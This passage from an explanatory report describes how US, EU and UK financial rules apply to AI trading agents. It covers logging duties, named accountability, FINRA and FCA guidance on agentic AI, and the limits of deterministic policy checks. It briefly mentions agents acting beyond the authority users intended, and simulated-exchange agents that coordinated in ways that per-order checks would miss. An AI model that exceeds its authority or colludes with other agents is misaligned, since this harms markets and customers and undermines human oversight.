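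| What it changed | comparison with the previous version |

No rule discussed here requires hash chains or replay. US record-keeping rules let brokers store electronic records with an audit trail that can recreate an original after someone changes or deletes it. A hash-chained log could support such a system, but it reveals a deletion without restoring the missing record, so the broker also needs a backup.

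The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decides whether people get loans would normally be covered, but the example agent would not, because the list does not include trading.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. A decision record covers only part of this duty, because the logs must also help people monitor how the AI system behaves. A lender should therefore store the model's version, inputs and outputs as well as the policy verdict.

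The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender should confirm the date in the Act's current consolidated text before relying on the delay.

### Named responsibility

US and EU rules both make particular people responsible for the controls. In the US, the broker's chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify every year that the controls comply with Rule 15c3-5 and that the firm has carried out its review. In the EU, senior management designates the people who authorise algorithms and review changes.

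The UK goes further with its Senior Managers Regime, binding rules that assign areas of a firm to named executives. The FCA can act against an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. At many UK firms, the employer must also certify each year that people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms are fit for the job.

Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it from an outside supplier.

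Signatures are good evidence of who made a decision only if each key belongs to one person, so a release signed by "risk-team" or by a deployment program is not enough. The firm should also keep a dated list of the executives responsible for the policy, since an investigation may start long after one of them has left.

### Guidance on AI agents

FINRA's annual oversight report tells brokers what its examiners have found and what they are watching. FINRA added a separate section on generative AI in the December 2025 edition (FINRA, 2025). The law firm Debevoise notes in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that this was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents. These include agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards.

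In its report, FINRA suggests that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must be involved. A policy engine, an enforcement point and decision records closely match these suggestions. But the report creates no new duty, and FINRA has not settled its approach. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) describes a January post in which FINRA asked brokers how they were handling agents while it continued to develop guidance.

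The FCA has published more, also without writing AI-specific rules, a position the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises as "No new AI rules". In September 2026 the FCA described "harness engineering", meaning the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its outputs useful and safe. A policy engine is one example. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, notes that the FCA was summarising what firms had told it, not setting expectations.

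On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its testing programmes. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance because firms found it hard to apply general rules to AI.

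Lawyers disagree about how much the FCA's examples help. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Both can be right, since a firm can learn from an example what a sensible control looks like and still not know whether its own version would pass an inspection.

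The FCA's statement of 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), deals with agents directly. Albu reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, the risks this creates, and the controls needed in real time and under stress. A written policy partly shows how much autonomy an agent has, because it lists exactly what the agent may do alone. Firms need separate evidence for controls under stress, such as a test in which prices fall 20%, one data feed fails and the agent tries to sell.

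The statement also covers firms that receive instructions from a customer's agent. They should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent is allowed to do, and consider whether to accept its payments. A signed payment mandate, like those in AP2, could supply some of this information, though the FCA does not require any particular technology.

The statement is backed by the Consumer Duty, which is binding. It requires firms that serve retail customers to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial aims. Six days after the statement, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers. So a UK firm that gave a retail agent no spending limit would struggle to argue that a large accidental loss was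 unforeseeable, even though no FCA rule sets a cap for agents.

### The US guidance that leaves agents out

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

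The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For a bank running the example agent, it therefore covers neither the language model nor the $50,000 order cap. If the bank added a cap on value at risk, the guidance would cover the statistical model that estimates the risk, but not the line of code that compares the estimate with the cap.

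The guidance excludes agents, but banks are still expected to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything it leaves out, according to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software company Roval AI. The exclusion doesn't mean that the regulators consider agents safe. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

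In July, the regulators were still only planning to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the consulting firm CRA in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). UK banks have a somewhat clearer starting point. In its model-risk statement, SS1/23, the PRA asks them to consider applying parts of the statement to complex rule-based methods that strongly affect business decisions, even if those methods don't count as models.

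### Whether a deterministic check is enough

Rule 15c3-5 and the EU standard both require systems that block bad orders before they reach the market. A deterministic policy check, a fixed comparison that always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, does this more reliably than a model acting as a judge. A supplier who tells a broker that such a check makes its agent compliant therefore has some basis for the claim.

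But code can be consistent and still break a regulator's rule. *Market Access Controls* describes a broker whose system imposed its hard block only after a customer had entered an order that breached the credit threshold. If the example engine worked this way and the agent had already spent $190,000 of its $200,000 daily cap, a $20,000 order would pass, bringing the total to $210,000, and the engine would block only the orders after it. Replay would give the same verdict every time, because the mistake is in the engine's own rule.

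The limits must also be reasonable, which Merrill Lynch's were not, and cover every order. FINRA found that some firms had left certain order types out of their price checks, and others had connected to new trading systems without adding controls there.

Firms also have duties after a trade. Brokers must send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, and FINRA faults firms that don't review trades for manipulation. EU firms must use automated surveillance to detect manipulation, and their real-time monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Checking orders one at a time would miss agents that coordinate, as GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru did in the simulated exchange.

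The claim fails most clearly for retail customers in the UK. An agent could buy ether for a cautious retiree at a fair price, within every cap in version 12, and still cause foreseeable harm. The firm has to know something about the customer and monitor the results.

A deterministic check can therefore meet these rules' requirement for automatic blocking, if its own rule is correct and every order passes through it. A supplier's certificate or a mathematical proof about the code can help show that the check meets this requirement. The firm still has to justify the limits, control and review them, monitor completed trades, and name the people responsible.

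### Decentralised markets and people's own agents

The example agent trades digital tokens for its operator's own account, so most of these rules don't apply to it. Rule 15c3-5 covers securities, and US regulators have generally treated ether as a commodity. Ether is also not normally a financial instrument under the EU standard. If the $2,000,000 belonged to customers, the operator would probably need regulatory permission to manage it and would then have duties to those customers.

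Rules that work through brokers have little effect in a market without brokers. In the $50 million swap on Aave's website, no broker stood between the trader and the SushiSwap pool, so nobody had a duty under Rule 15c3-5 to reject the order. The EU's crypto-asset law, MiCA, covers companies that provide services such as exchange and custody, but excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. It is still unclear how much control a company can keep over a website or a contract before this exclusion stops applying.

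A person who runs an agent on their own brokerage account generally has no legal duty to limit its spending. The broker must apply its own limits, but these may be far too loose for an individual customer. Market manipulation and sanctions laws still apply to the customer, and blaming the agent may not be a defence.

The FCA's advice to consumers is voluntary. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. A sensible arrangement is to allow automatic payments up to a low cap and require approval for anything larger.

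The company that supplies an agent may have broader duties than the agent's user. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a firm can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. If its agent moves money, arranges loans or makes investment decisions, the firm has to work out which of those activities need the FCA's permission. An update can change which permissions are needed, so a supplier should check its legal position before it gives an agent a new tool.

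The range of activities that need authorisation may change. After the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January 2026, the regulator undertook to review that range within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are. Both bind regulated firms, so they will help users of an independent agent only if the agent's supplier, or a company the agent deals with, is regulated.
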